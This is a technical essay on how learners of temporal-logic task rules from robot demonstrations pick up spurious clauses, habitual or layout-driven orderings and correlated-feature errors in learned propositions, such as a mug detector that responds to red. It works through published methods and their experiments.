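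The conjunction F m ∧ F r still has an advantage, because a stricter formula can't have a higher random rate than a looser one. It therefore always scores at least as well as F m while both fit the demonstrations. In the first kitchen they tie, since picking up the mug means picking up something red. This is better than doubling, which would give the conjunction a growing lead. But the search goes from strict formulas to loose ones and skips any formula that fits no more demonstrations than a stricter one directly before it. If F m ∧ F r is a candidate and comes directly before F m, the program never scores F m.

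In a grid-world experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the method picked the intended rule, "do not recharge while wet", out of 930 candidates from five demonstrations. They did not test features that always occur together. The method also requires a model of the environment. Computing exactly how often random actions satisfy a rule is hard in general, although in that small world each computation took under half a second on average.

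### Looking for a cheaper run

In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson assume that the teacher tries to complete the task efficiently, for instance by taking a short path. The learner proposes a formula and then searches for a run that satisfies it more efficiently than the demonstration. If it finds one, the formula must be missing a requirement, because otherwise the teacher would have taken the more efficient run. The learner adds that run as a negative example and proposes another formula.

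In the mug example, whether the demonstration distinguishes F m from F r depends on the layout. Suppose the teacher's run has a cost of 10, and a red sponge lies closer than the mug, so that the same task with the sponge would have a cost of 6. Under F r, the teacher has wasted effort, which counts against F r. Under F m, no lower-cost run was available. The mug is red and m and r agree at every step, but the demonstration still favors F m because the teacher walked past the sponge.

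People are not perfectly efficient, so the learner allows some slack δ and rejects a formula only if the lower-cost run has a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.2, the threshold is 8.3 and the learner rejects F r because of the sponge run. With δ = 0.7, the value that Chou and colleagues used for human demonstrations of a robot arm, the threshold is 5.9 and the learner keeps F r. At that setting, the learner rejects a formula only if the other run's cost is more than 41% lower than the demonstration's.

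In this example, a lower-cost run can never refute F m ∧ F r, because adding a requirement can't lower the cost of the task. The learner avoids the conjunction because it tries smaller formulas first and returns F m before reaching it. The arm experiment contains a similar case. The robot had to press a faucet button, grasp a cup and bring it to a customer, and both demonstrations also passed through a region where the robot could have handed over the cup. The learned formula leaves that region out. Chou and colleagues give two reasons: the smallest formula that fit was too small to include the region, and passing through it added no cost to explain. A lower-cost run refuted each of the learner's first two formulas, which were too loose, and the third was the true formula.

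If the mug is the only red object, the lowest-cost runs for F m and F r are identical, so cost cannot break the tie between them. Equal costs can hide an ordering in the same way. The assumption can also lead the learner to reject the intended formula. If the teacher goes well out of the way to pass the doorway purely from habit, the intended formula allows a lower-cost run, and the learner rejects it in favour of one that requires the doorway. The search for lower-cost runs is also incomplete on complex robots, and the learner keeps a wrong formula whenever the search misses the run that would refute it.

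Tumova and colleagues' 2026 survey still cites the work of Shah's and Chou's groups as its examples of learning LTL from demonstrations. Other methods, such as those of Roy and Huang, let the learner ask the teacher to judge new traces, so they rely less on a rule for breaking ties.

### Learners that tolerate faulty traces

Suppose the teacher gives ten demonstrations with the red mug and then one with a blue mug and nothing red in the gripper. A learner that must fit every trace, such as Neider and Gavran's, has to drop F r and F m ∧ F r. But if every demonstration uses the red mug and an unreliable mug detector fails throughout one of them, the same learner drops F m and keeps F r. A learner that tolerates errors can avoid this, but it may also treat the blue-mug run as an error.

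*Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner that has to classify only a share 1 − κ of the traces correctly, where κ is a tolerance set by the user. F r misclassifies one of the eleven traces, or 9.1%, so it is acceptable at κ = 0.10, a value used in the paper's experiments. The learner would probably still choose F m here, because the solver maximises the number of correctly classified traces and F m is the same size as F r but makes no errors. The risk of learning the wrong formula is greater when it is shorter than the right one, because the search for a minimal formula can stop before it reaches the longer one. For one strategy of a simulated pushing robot, Gaglione and colleagues obtained a formula of size 2 in 37 seconds that misclassified 19.33% of 300 traces, and one of size 3 in 38 minutes that misclassified 15.67%.

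The maximum-entropy method tolerates errors by assuming that the teacher satisfies the formula only some of the time. In the kitchen with four mugs, one of them red, the blue-mug run lowers the teacher's success rate for F r from 1 to 10/11. At that rate, the formula of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues still favours F r over F m by about 16,000 to 1, because random actions often satisfy F m and each success is therefore only weak evidence for it. F m would be favoured only if at least four of the eleven runs used a mug of another colour.

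The outcome is less clear for the clause-counting learner. Shah and colleagues chose the penalty so that one failing demonstration cancels four satisfying ones. If the failure cancels four of the doublings in favour of F r, ten red mugs and one blue leave odds of 4 · 2⁶ = 256 to 1 in favour of keeping F r. If it cancels all the support that four demonstrations gave the longer formula, the odds are thousands to one against F r. The penalty as printed in the paper supports the second reading. But the learner's best formula for table setting kept an ordering that four of the 71 demonstrations broke, which is hard to explain on that reading. This result fits the first reading better, though the sampler may simply never have found the better formula.

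#### A test of trace repair

The July 2026 method of Fahim and colleagues tolerates up to k wrong entries in each recorded trace, where an entry is the truth value of one proposition at one step. For each recorded trace, the learner builds a group of all traces that differ from it in at most k entries (a Hamming distance of at most k). A formula needs to agree with only one trace in each group. The learner then looks for the smallest formula that leaves at most a share κ of the groups unexplained.

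Fahim and colleagues did not test propositions that occur together, but the definitions are precise enough to work through the mug by hand. Set k = 1 and κ = 0, so that every group needs an explanation. The blue-mug demonstration is

{d}, {m}, {m, w}, {m, s}

Changing one entry gives

{d}, {m, r}, {m, w}, {m, s}

which satisfies F r. The separating demonstration no longer separates anything, and F m and F r are tied again with no errors each. Recording more blue mugs doesn't help. Every trace has its own allowance of k changes, and the method charges nothing for using it, so a hundred blue-mug runs need a hundred repairs and F r still fits perfectly. An "eventually" clause about a single proposition needs only one true entry, so for any k ≥ 1 no positive demonstration can refute it.

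A negative demonstration can. Suppose the teacher rejects a run in which the robot carries a red sponge to both places:

{d}, {r}, {r, w}, {r, s}

F m is already false here. Making F r false requires changes at three steps, which is more than k = 1 or k = 2 allows, so the learner has to reject F r. This result requires the wrong object to stay in the gripper for more than k steps.

A more basic problem is that the definition lets a single proposition r, with no operators, fit any set of labelled traces when k ≥ 1 and changes are allowed anywhere. The formula r depends only on step 0, so one change can make it true or false on any trace. A search for the smallest formula would therefore stop at r. The user's list of critical propositions prevents this if it contains at least two.

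Even with such a list, some of the published formulas describe a regularity instead of the rule. In one experiment, the true rule was that when a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. The user required the formula to mention the air conditioning and the occupancy. In three of four settings, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". This formula leaves out the temperature and, as Fahim and colleagues acknowledge, reverses cause and effect. They set κ to 0.25 in these runs, so a formula could also leave up to a quarter of the groups unexplained.

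Restricting repairs to signals known to be unreliable would avoid much of the trouble. If only the position sensor drops readings, the learner could change w and s but not r, and the blue-mug run would again refute F r. But if the colour detector is unreliable, a blue mug and a red mug that the detector misread can produce the same trace, and no rule for repairing traces can distinguish them.

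## Orderings that hold in every demonstration by habit, layout or chance

A learner can find precedence constraints just by comparing when each proposition first becomes true. The doorway comes first in both D1 and D2, which accounts for four of the ten unwanted constraints that fit both demonstrations: ¬m U d, ¬r U d, ¬w U d and ¬s U d.

Some learners explicitly treat an order seen in every demonstration as a required order. They store the task as a task precedence graph, in which the nodes are steps and a path from one step to another means that the first must come before the second. Pardowitz, Knoop and colleagues (2007), in *Incremental Learning of Tasks From User Demonstrations, Past Experiences, and Vocal Comments*, built such graphs for household tasks like laying a table. As Röfer, Stepanova and Valada describe the method in *TaPeR* (2026), it keeps every ordering constraint until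 a demonstration contradicts it. The graph therefore fixes the whole sequence after one demonstration, and later demonstrations can only remove constraints. Pardowitz and colleagues accept that one demonstration does not fully show which steps can be reordered, but they still want the robot to start from one because asking for several at the outset would annoy the user.

An order that the teacher doesn't require can still hold in every demonstration. The teacher may choose the order at random and happen to choose the same one each time, the building's layout may make that order the shortest, or the teacher may follow it out of habit. The traces can look identical in all three cases, but collecting more demonstrations of the same kind reliably rules out only the orderings that arose by chance.

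### Orders that survive by chance

Suppose the robot has to visit waypoints a and b in either order, and the teacher tosses a coin each time. The probability that a comes first in all n demonstrations is (1/2)ⁿ, and the probability that b does is the same. Both cannot happen, so the pair keeps one order throughout with probability

2 · (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n)

With k free waypoints there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If the teacher draws the whole sequence at random, each pair is still equally likely to fall either way, a fact that McDiarmid, Penman and Iliopoulos (2016), in *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders*, also use. The expected number of spurious orders is then

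k(k − 1)/2 · 2^(1−n)

As before, the average holds even though the pairs are not independent. Five free waypoints make ten pairs, which on average give 10 spurious orders after one demonstration, 2.5 after three, 0.625 after five and about 0.02 after ten. Doubling the number of waypoints roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and two more demonstrations offset the increase.

Spurious orders disappear more slowly as demonstrations accumulate if the task has a genuine ordering constraint elsewhere. Suppose waypoints 1, 3 and 5 must come in that order, 2 and 4 can go anywhere, and the teacher picks at random among the 20 permitted sequences. Waypoint 2 is equally likely to fall into any of the four slots around 1, 3 and 5, and only one of these is before waypoint 1. So 1 precedes 2 with probability 3/4, and this pair keeps the same order in all n demonstrations with probability (3/4)ⁿ + (1/4)ⁿ.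 Four of the seven free pairs have this 3-to-1 split, and the other three are equally likely to come in either order. The expected number of spurious orders is 1.14 after five demonstrations and 0.23 after ten. With five free waypoints, the figure after ten demonstrations would be less than a tenth as large.

Shah and colleagues tested this task and two others with a simulated agent moving in a plane. One task had four waypoints in a fixed order, one had the partial order just described, and one had five waypoints in any order. Each demonstration also had five randomly placed threats, and the agent skipped any waypoint that a threat covered. For the two tasks whose order was not fully fixed, they ran the learner with each of two priors over orderings. The chain prior arranges the waypoints in separate chains with no constraints between them. The forest prior arranges them in branching trees,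 where each waypoint must precede all those below it.

On the partly ordered task, the true formula was among the learner's top five under both priors from ten demonstrations on. On the unordered task it was the single most probable formula from ten demonstrations on, again under both priors, though the forest prior left more surplus orders among the other candidates. This is about what the calculation predicts. (The forest prior also made the opposite mistake. On the fully ordered task it still had not recovered every required order after 30 demonstrations.)

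The skipped waypoints make elimination slower than the formula suggests, because a run that skips a or b cannot show b before a. If each waypoint is accessible with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a demonstration refutes a given order with probability 0.8² / 2 = 0.32. Five free waypoints have 20 possible ordering clauses, counting both directions, and on average 20 · 0.68¹⁰ ≈ 0.42 of them remain after ten demonstrations.

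A program has no habits unless someone writes them in, so these results don't carry over to human teachers.

### Orders that people keep by habit

If a teacher puts a before b with probability h, independently in each demonstration, then a and b appear in the same order in all n demonstrations with probability hⁿ + (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Probability h of "a first" | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
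| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 63% | 24% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 91% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten demonstrations are plenty for a coin toss and nearly useless against someone who breaks a habit one time in twenty.

The dinner-table task probably contains such a case. It fixed the order of the plates and the bowl but left the order of the cutlery free. With the chain prior, Shah and colleagues found the true formula among the top five for every number of demonstrations they tried. With the forest prior, the learner added orderings the task didn't require. Given all 71 demonstrations, its best formula required the fork before the spoon, an order that only four of them broke.

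Shah and colleagues do not investigate why people put the fork down first. Habit is a good candidate, but the cutlery's starting position could have the same effect. The figure of 67 out of 71 may also overstate the regularity, because the meal determined which pieces belonged on the table, and a setting missing either the spoon or the fork satisfies the clause automatically.

It is also unclear whether the published scoring rule should have kept the fork clause at all. The true formula has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the plates and the bowl. The fork clause makes 13, and under the clause-counting likelihood each of the 67 satisfying demonstrations doubles the odds in its favour. The rest depends on the penalty for the four violations. Its verbal description has the two readings explained earlier: one violation cancels either four doublings or the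 full credit of four satisfying demonstrations. The printed definition is

ε = 4 · log 2 · (number of possible clauses)

With 37 possible clauses and natural logarithms, ε is about 103. The printed likelihood uses ε as a score, in the same position as the 2¹² = 4,096 that a satisfied 12-clause formula would get. The log 2 in the definition of ε suggests that it was meant as a logarithm rather than a score.

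| Reading of the penalty | Doublings lost per violation | Balance after 71 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| cancels four doublings | 4 | 51 for the fork clause |
| printed ε, used as a score | 5.3 | 46 for |
| cancels the full credit of four demonstrations | 64 | 189 against |
| printed ε, used as a logarithm | 160 | 573 against |

The upper two readings explain the result with the forest prior. But they should produce the fork clause just as strongly with the chain prior, because neither prior shifts the odds on this clause by more than ten to one. The true formula would then have had a negligible probability, but it stayed in the top five. The lower two readings fit the result with the chain prior but cannot explain the fork clause, unless the sampler missed a better formula.

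The explanation based on the priors has a similar problem. Shah and colleagues write that the forest prior leans towards longer chains, but the published settings imply the opposite. For five waypoints, the chain prior orders about 5.2 of the ten pairs on average, and the forest prior orders fewer than two. The experiment therefore shows that a learner of this kind can return an order that people usually followed but did not have to follow. The published settings do not explain why it did so with one prior in particular.

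Röfer and colleagues studied the effect of habit more directly. Their method initially assumes that both orders of a pair are equally likely, then computes the probability, given the data, that a tends to come before b. If a came first in all n demonstrations, this probability is 1 − 2^−(n+1), which is 0.875 for two demonstrations and 0.996 for seven. A high probability doesn't mean that a must come first, though. If a came first in nine of ten demonstrations, the method still gives 0.994, although the tenth proves that the order is optional.

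The method therefore also takes the objects into account. It keeps the full value when two steps have a suitable connection, such as when the robot must pick up a cup before putting it down, or pick up tongs before moving sausages with them. It also gives weight to an order when the position of the first object helps predict where the second one goes, as a plate's position does for the cutlery. Otherwise it multiplies the value by 0.05, so even a perfectly regular order between unrelated objects counts for little.

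To test this, Röfer and colleagues recorded eight tasks with up to 14 steps and deliberately varied the order of execution. They drew small samples of demonstrations, either evenly or with a preference for similar orders to imitate a teacher with habits. They scored each learned graph by F1, which combines the share of its links that are correct with the share of correct links that it contains. On the biased samples, the full method scored 0.92, down from 0.95, and the rule that keeps every uncontradicted order scored 0.82. On the evenly drawn samples, that rule scored higher than the full method with more than about three demonstrations. Object cues are therefore most useful when demonstrations are very few or all alike.

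An older collection that they also used has 25 demonstrations for each of 16 tasks, and for some of these tasks alternative orders are rare or missing. If a coin toss decided the order of two propositions in each demonstration, all 25 would show the same order about once in 17 million attempts, so where the order never varies, something other than chance must have kept it fixed.

The cue can also mislead. If someone wants the stove off before the window opens, the method would discount that order as a habit because the two objects are unrelated.

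### Orders that the layout favours

In the running example, the robot may pass the doorway first because its charging dock is in the hall and the doorway is the only way into the kitchen. No correct run from that dock can contradict ¬w U d, and the clause is harmless while the dock stays there. If the owner moves the dock into the kitchen, the clause will make the robot go to the doorway unnecessarily before it goes to the sink.

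More often, the layout allows several orders but makes one of them shorter. A teacher who prefers short paths then chooses that order every time, without following a rule or even a habit about order.

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* covers the opposite case, in which the teacher does require the order. In the paper's example, the formula is (¬p₂ U p₁) ∧ F p₂, and one demonstration goes through p₁ and then p₂ along the shortest path. That path is also the shortest for F p₁ ∧ F p₂, which requires no order. Since the order doesn't lengthen the path, no shorter path exists that could rule out the looser formula. A second demonstration, starting where following the order makes the path longer, is needed to distinguish the two.

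Chou and colleagues make the same point with a longer task, in which a simulated robot must go to a mug, then to a coffee machine and then to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration, the learner inferred that the mug must come before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine must come before the goal, because the shortest path visited them in that order anyway. They then added a demonstration on a different floor plan, where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. The learner first proposed a formula without any order, found a shorter path that satisfied it, and returned the true formula on the next attempt.

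The starting position can determine whether a demonstration gives evidence that an order is required. In the experiment with the robot arm, one of the rejected formulas allowed the robot to visit the faucet button and the cup in either order. Starting from the left, the arm could have saved effort by visiting the cup first, so the teacher's choice to visit the button first was evidence that the order was required. The demonstration from the right gave no such evidence, because visiting the cup first would not have saved any effort.

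Chou and colleagues prove that stronger assumptions about the teacher's efficiency rule out more formulas, but these assumptions cannot decide between formulas whose best runs have the same cost. When the layout already explains an order, the learner's design determines which mistake it risks. A learner that counts clauses will include the order, which makes it too strict if the teacher didn't intend it. A learner that looks for lower-cost runs can leave the order out, and if the teacher did intend it, the robot may violate it in a building with a different layout.

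### What an extra order costs

Shah and colleagues sort the orders that their learner finds into correct ones, incorrect ones that reverse a true constraint, and extra ones, which in their view cause no incorrect behaviour. But even an extra order between two places that the robot must visit anyway can make an easy task hard or impossible.

In one test, Röfer and colleagues had a real robot take a cube, which stood for a shopping bag, to three shops in any order. Suppose a robot learns such a task from a teacher who lives near the baker and always goes there before the butcher, and it adds that order to the formula. The robot then works for someone at the other end of the street, with the butcher 1 km away and the baker 3 km away. If it could choose the order, it would stop at the butcher on the way to the baker and travel 3 km. With the extra order, it has to pass the butcher, go to the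 baker and come back 2 km, which makes 5 km in total. Pardowitz and colleagues write that a robot that knows the order is free can optimise speed, energy use and path length.

If the butcher shuts at noon and the baker opens at one, the robot can still do the shopping, but only by going to the butcher first, which the learned formula forbids. Unlike in the earlier case of the closed doorway, the teacher wanted the robot to visit every place the formula requires, so only the order makes the formula impossible to satisfy.

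The number of surplus ordering clauses in a formula, used as a score in the waypoint and dinner-table experiments, is a poor measure of how much freedom the robot loses. McDiarmid and colleagues compare two ways of partly ordering six items. Two separate chains of three have 6 ordered pairs and allow 20 of the 720 possible sequences. Fixing one item first and one last, with the other four free in between, gives 9 ordered pairs but allows 24 sequences. A formula with more surplus clauses can therefore be less restrictive.

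Losing the freedom to choose the order of subgoals matters more for systems that can use it. In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026), policies for a simulated robot arm receive a whole formula, including precedence clauses, and choose the order of the subgoals wherever the formula leaves it open. The test used 128 formulas absent from training. A policy that follows its formula well will also follow an order that was included in the formula by accident.

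When a formula is used to judge executions, an extra ordering can make it reject correct ones. Shah and colleagues also learned formulas from 24 simulated air-combat exercises, in which an expert had marked each objective as achieved or failed. For the objective of destroying a ground target, the formula required the friendly side to shoot down every enemy aircraft before the time window for the attack closed. Shah and colleagues remark that shooting them all down seems unnecessary. The formula would classify a mission as failed if it hit the target but one enemy aircraft escaped.

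On exercises held out from training, the formulas for this objective had a weighted F1 score of 0.712 with the chain prior and 0.676 with the forest prior. The two priors scored the same on the other two objectives. Shah and colleagues suggest that the forest prior's longer chains might lead it to reject more successful missions. With 24 exercises, the difference may be due to chance, but in offering this explanation they accept that unnecessary ordering constraints can cause missions to be misclassified.

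## Correlated features in learned propositions, such as colour and identity

So far the labelling function has been correct: m was true exactly when the gripper held a mug. On a real robot, a camera and a trained network often supply m, and the network may have learned from the same red mugs as the formula. It is also possible that nobody put mugs on the list of propositions. A robot that carries a red sponge to the sink and leaves the blue mug behind could therefore have any of three faults:

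- a wrong clause: the list contains m and r, both detectors work, and the learner has chosen F r
- a wrong detector: the formula contains F m, as the teacher intended, but the detector for m responds to red
- a missing proposition: the list has r but not m, so the learner returns F r for lack of anything better

All three cases look the same in the demonstrations because the learned formula holds in D1 and D2 each time. A wrong clause and a wrong detector even produce identical recorded traces, and a missing proposition only removes m from them. The cases differ when the teacher adds a correct run with a blue mug and nothing red.

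| | Wrong clause | Wrong detector | Missing proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause about the object | F r | F m | F r |
| Recorded trace of the blue-mug run | {d}, {m}, {m, w}, {m, s} | {d}, ∅, {w}, {s} | {d}, ∅, {w}, {s} |
| Clause after learning again | F m | none | none |
| Repair | another clause | a retrained detector | a new proposition with its own detector |

The third row is for a learner that must fit every demonstration. This learner recovers from a wrong clause, but either of the other faults leaves it with F w ∧ F s ∧ (¬s U w), which the robot can satisfy with an empty gripper.

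Simpler checks also distinguish the two faults. A person who reads the formula can spot F r, but F m looks right even when its detector is wrong. Testing the detector on two photographs, one of a blue mug and one of a red sponge, exposes that fault without a robot run. The log of the sponge run can reveal a wrong clause, because r is recorded as true and m as false, which should alert anyone who wanted a mug. If the detector is wrong, m is recorded as true throughout, so the sponge appears in the log as a mug.

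### Learning propositions from labelled runs

The usual way to train a detector is to label many images by hand. Some recent systems avoid this by reversing the learning problem, so that the formula is known and the propositions must be learned. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a factory. A network receives sequences of images that show cutting, welding, inspecting and packaging. Each sequence has one label, saying whether it obeys the rule that packaging must come after inspection. The individual images have no labels, so the network must use the sequence labels to learn which activity each image shows, a task known as symbol grounding.

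For this to work, an error in the label has to lead back to the images. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, turn the formula into a state machine and run it on probabilities. At step t the network outputs a probability pₜ[i] for each symbol i. If qₜ is the vector of probabilities of the machine's states, and Mᵢ is the matrix of transitions that symbol i causes, then

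qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] · (qₜ₋₁ Mᵢ)

The machine for the formula F w, for example, has two states, "not yet at the sink" and "done". If the network gives the sink a probability of 0.7 at the first step and 0.5 at the second, the machine is in "done" after the second step with probability 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.85. If the label is "satisfied", the loss is −ln 0.85 ≈ 0.16, and training changes little. If the label is "violated", the loss is −ln 0.15 ≈ 1.9, and training lowers both probabilities.

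Umili and colleagues used rewards instead of a single label per run. Their agent moved around a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell, and received a higher reward the closer the machine came to its final state. The network learned too little from rewards given only on completion, because they contained no information about which items the agent had passed on the way. With the graded rewards, the agent did nearly as well as one that had the true labelling function.

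### Renamings that fit every label

The factory rule mentions neither cutting nor welding, so a network that calls cutting images "welding" and welding images "cutting", or calls both "cutting", still gets all the labels right. Such a mistake is a reasoning shortcut, which Umili and colleagues define as a renaming α of the symbols, other than the identity, that doesn't change the formula's result on any example. The renaming may give two symbols the same new name.

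Shortcuts can also affect symbols that the formula does mention. Suppose a network has to sort images into three places, w (sink), s (shelf) and o (elsewhere), with exactly one true at each step. If the known formula is F w ∧ F s, the network can swap the sink and the shelf. The swap does not change whether a run visits both places, so no labelled run of any length can reveal the error.

With the ordering clause, F w ∧ F s ∧ (¬s U w), the swap fails because it turns the correct run o, w, s into o, s, w, which breaks the rule. The correct run alone leaves six of the 27 renamings, the true one and five that rename "elsewhere" as the sink. The rejected runs o, s (the robot never reaches the sink) and o, w (it never reaches the shelf) remove those five, so three short labelled runs are enough to identify all three places.

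Some shortcuts come from the formula and others from gaps in the data. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example of the first kind. A car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights stops exactly when it should, even if the training data contain every combination of the two. If the same network is used in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on with people in the road.

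### Counting the shortcuts that no data can remove

Umili and colleagues call a shortcut unremovable if it survives every possible run. A direct search would take each renaming in turn and test whether the renamed formula is equivalent to the original. With |P| symbols there are |P|^|P| renamings, or 3,125 for five symbols, and each equivalence test is itself expensive. Their algorithm tests renamings on runs that grow one step at a time:

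1. Start with every renaming as a candidate, and give each one a set of test runs that contains all runs of length one.
2. Feed each test run to the state machine twice, once as it is and once renamed. If the outputs differ, discard the renaming, since longer runs cannot rescue it.
3. Extend the test runs of the surviving renamings by one symbol.
4. Do not extend a run if the original and the renamed version have both reached states that the machine can never leave, because nothing that follows can change the outputs.
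5. Leave out an extension if the new symbol changes the state in neither version, because the shorter run already covers whatever comes next.
6. Stop when no set of test runs grows any more. The remaining renamings are the unremovable shortcuts, plus the correct naming.

(The printed pseudocode deletes a renaming once its test runs stop growing, so it would return an empty list. The accompanying explanation describes the procedure above.)

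The algorithm took 0.2 to 1 second for each of eight formulas over five symbols, with one symbol true per step, while direct search took 214 to 668 seconds. The published totals include the correct naming and are easy to reproduce by hand, because symbols in the formula can swap names only if the swap doesn't change the formula's meaning, and symbols outside it can swap names freely with each other.

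| Formula | Ways to name the symbols in it | Ways to name the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ F b | 2 | 3³ = 27 | 54 |
| F(a ∧ F b) | 1 | 3³ = 27 | 27 |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 6 | 2² = 4 | 24 |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c | 2 | 2² = 4 | 8 |
| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F c | 1 | 2² = 4 | 4 |

The formula F a ∧ F b allows 54 namings. Specifying an order, as in F(a ∧ F b), halves that number because the names a and b can no longer be swapped. Mentioning another symbol reduces the number more, and adding "never c" to F a ∧ F b leaves 8 namings. The 26 wrong namings for F(a ∧ F b) don't affect how the robot performs that task, but they matter as soon as another task involves one of the confused symbols.

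In all eight formulas the machine only moves forward. A formula such as G(a → F b), "every a needs a later b", lets the machine go back and forth between two states forever. Neither stopping rule then applies, and the test runs keep growing. A program could avoid this by recording which pairs of states it has already compared, because there are finitely many pairs.

The restriction to one symbol per step is more serious for the mug, because m and r are true together. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, point out that each set of propositions can count as a separate symbol. This works in principle, but the five propositions of the running example then become 32 symbols with 32³² (about 10⁴⁸) renamings.

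### Why a count of zero does not rule out the colour error

This count would not include a detector that responds to red. Suppose the known formula is F m, and in all the labelled runs the gripper holds either a red mug or nothing. Then "mug", "red", "mug and red" and "mug or red" all fit every label as detectors for m, just as they fitted earlier as parts of a formula.

More data can remove this shortcut if they include two kinds of run. An accepted run with a blue mug eliminates "red" and "mug and red", and a rejected run with a red sponge eliminates "red" and "mug or red". Either run alone leaves one wrong detector. The algorithm assumes that the data contain every possible run, so it reports no unremovable shortcut for F m, however many red mugs the real data contain.

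Marconato and colleagues count every renaming that preserves the labels of the combinations that occur in the data, then subtract one for the correct naming. But a renaming can only confuse a mug with something red if colour is one of the symbols. If the list contains m (mug) but not r (red), a detector that fires on red is right about every mug in the training data, and it counts as correct.

Position can mislead a detector in the same way as colour. Umili and colleagues kept the items in fixed cells, so a network could recognise "pickaxe" by the agent's position. In one version of the experiment, the agent's coordinates were the network's only input. Pannacci and colleagues used a new layout for every episode, because with a fixed layout the network would need to recognise only one image per symbol.

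### Repairs from recent work

Pannacci and colleagues trained a single detector network on 10,000 formulas at once. The reward was 1 when a run satisfied its formula, −1 when it made the formula impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise, so it did not reflect partial progress. In the grid world, the network's accuracy converged within the first 5% of training. On tasks made of parallel sequences, the agent's average return was 1.000, the same as with the true labelling function. In a second world with coloured zones, the detector exceeded 95% accuracy even on a set of tasks that none of the agents learned to perform.

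Using several different tasks helps because a renaming has to fit all their formulas at once. Marconato and colleagues describe joint training on several tasks as training on the conjunction of their rules. This can help even when the tasks do not specify an order. F w ∧ F s alone allows the sink and the shelf to swap names, and F s ∧ F d alone allows the shelf and the doorway to do so. But only the shelf appears in both formulas, so together they identify all three places. Using several tasks does not separate mugs from red things if every task uses the same red mug.

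Hand-made labels are the most direct remedy, but they can share the correlation. A detector trained on a thousand labelled pictures of red mugs, with nothing else red in view, can still rely on colour. Marconato and colleagues warn that in the worst case someone must label every combination of concepts. They also review a method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) that needs fewer labels because it represents each concept by the average of a few labelled examples. If examples of a concept form a tight cluster, one example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling, but red mugs may well cluster because they are red. According to the review, both remedies removed all shortcuts in several artificial benchmarks, but neither did so in the driving task.

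Other methods look for shortcuts without labelling any concepts. One trains several networks until they all predict the labels well, then compares their detectors. Disagreement suggests shortcuts, but agreement does little to rule them out. For colour, agreement may be misleading, because red may be easier for all the networks to learn than the shape of a mug. Marconato and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Takemura and colleagues that checks whether a set of constraints allows only the intended naming. Checking that no two names can be swapped is not enough, because a more complicated renaming may still satisfy the constraints.

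Faster training does not solve the problem either. The system by Andreoni and colleagues evaluates the formula directly, using degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and needs no state machine. It handles larger problems and is about as accurate overall as the best earlier method. But Marconato and colleagues show that which definite renamings fit depends on the rule, the data and what the network can represent, not on how the system reasons. If one system can swap the names of the sink and the shelf, so can another with the same kind of network.

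### Distance from a person, distance from a laptop

All these methods assume that the right symbol exists. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied what happens when it is missing. Their robot learned a cost function instead of a formula but faced the same problem as a learner without m on its list.

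Twelve people took a robot arm that held a cup of coffee and guided it from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to a point just above a table. The robot could explain their movements by three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. It considered many ways θ of weighting these features, and for each one it also estimated a confidence β. The probability of a path x was proportional to

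e^(−β · cost of x under θ)

If β is 0, every path is equally likely under every weighting, so the robot learns nothing about θ from a demonstration. If β is large, the person almost always chooses a path with nearly the lowest cost. When no weighting explains a demonstration well, the most probable values of β are low under every weighting, which the robot can treat as a sign that a feature may be missing.

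The participants first had to keep the cup away from the laptop, a feature the robot knew. Ten of the 12 demonstrations led it to the correct weighting with high confidence, but in the other two, people came too close to the laptop. When Bobu and colleagues combined all 12, the weighting was still correct, but because of those two demonstrations the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the best demonstrations.

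Next, the participants had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for that. It had low confidence in every weighting after one demonstration, and even less after all 12, which correctly indicated that a feature was missing.

Bobu and colleagues then repeated the task from a different starting position, and the demonstrations fell into two groups. Some paths that avoided the person also stayed well clear of the laptop. After one of these, the robot was highly confident that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop. Other paths took the shortest way around the person, regardless of the laptop. After one of those, the robot spread its belief evenly over all weightings, at the lowest confidence. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence stayed low, but the robot slightly favoured the laptop explanation.

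Bobu and colleagues call the confident mistake a clear limitation of their method. The warning depends on how badly the known features fit, and a correlated feature fits well. Only the second group's demonstrations kept the robot from attributing the behaviour to the laptop. If everyone had avoided both, more demonstrations would probably have strengthened the wrong belief.

The laptop would take the person's place in an "always" clause. Let p mean "the cup is near the person" and l "the cup is near the laptop". If p is missing from the list, G ¬l fits all the paths in the first group. A path from the second group that comes near the laptop refutes G ¬l, but a learner that only checks which clauses fit would drop the clause without any sign that a proposition is missing. A learner that looks for runs that take less effort, like that of Chou and colleagues, might detect the omission, because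 the detour around the person takes extra effort that none of its formulas can account for.

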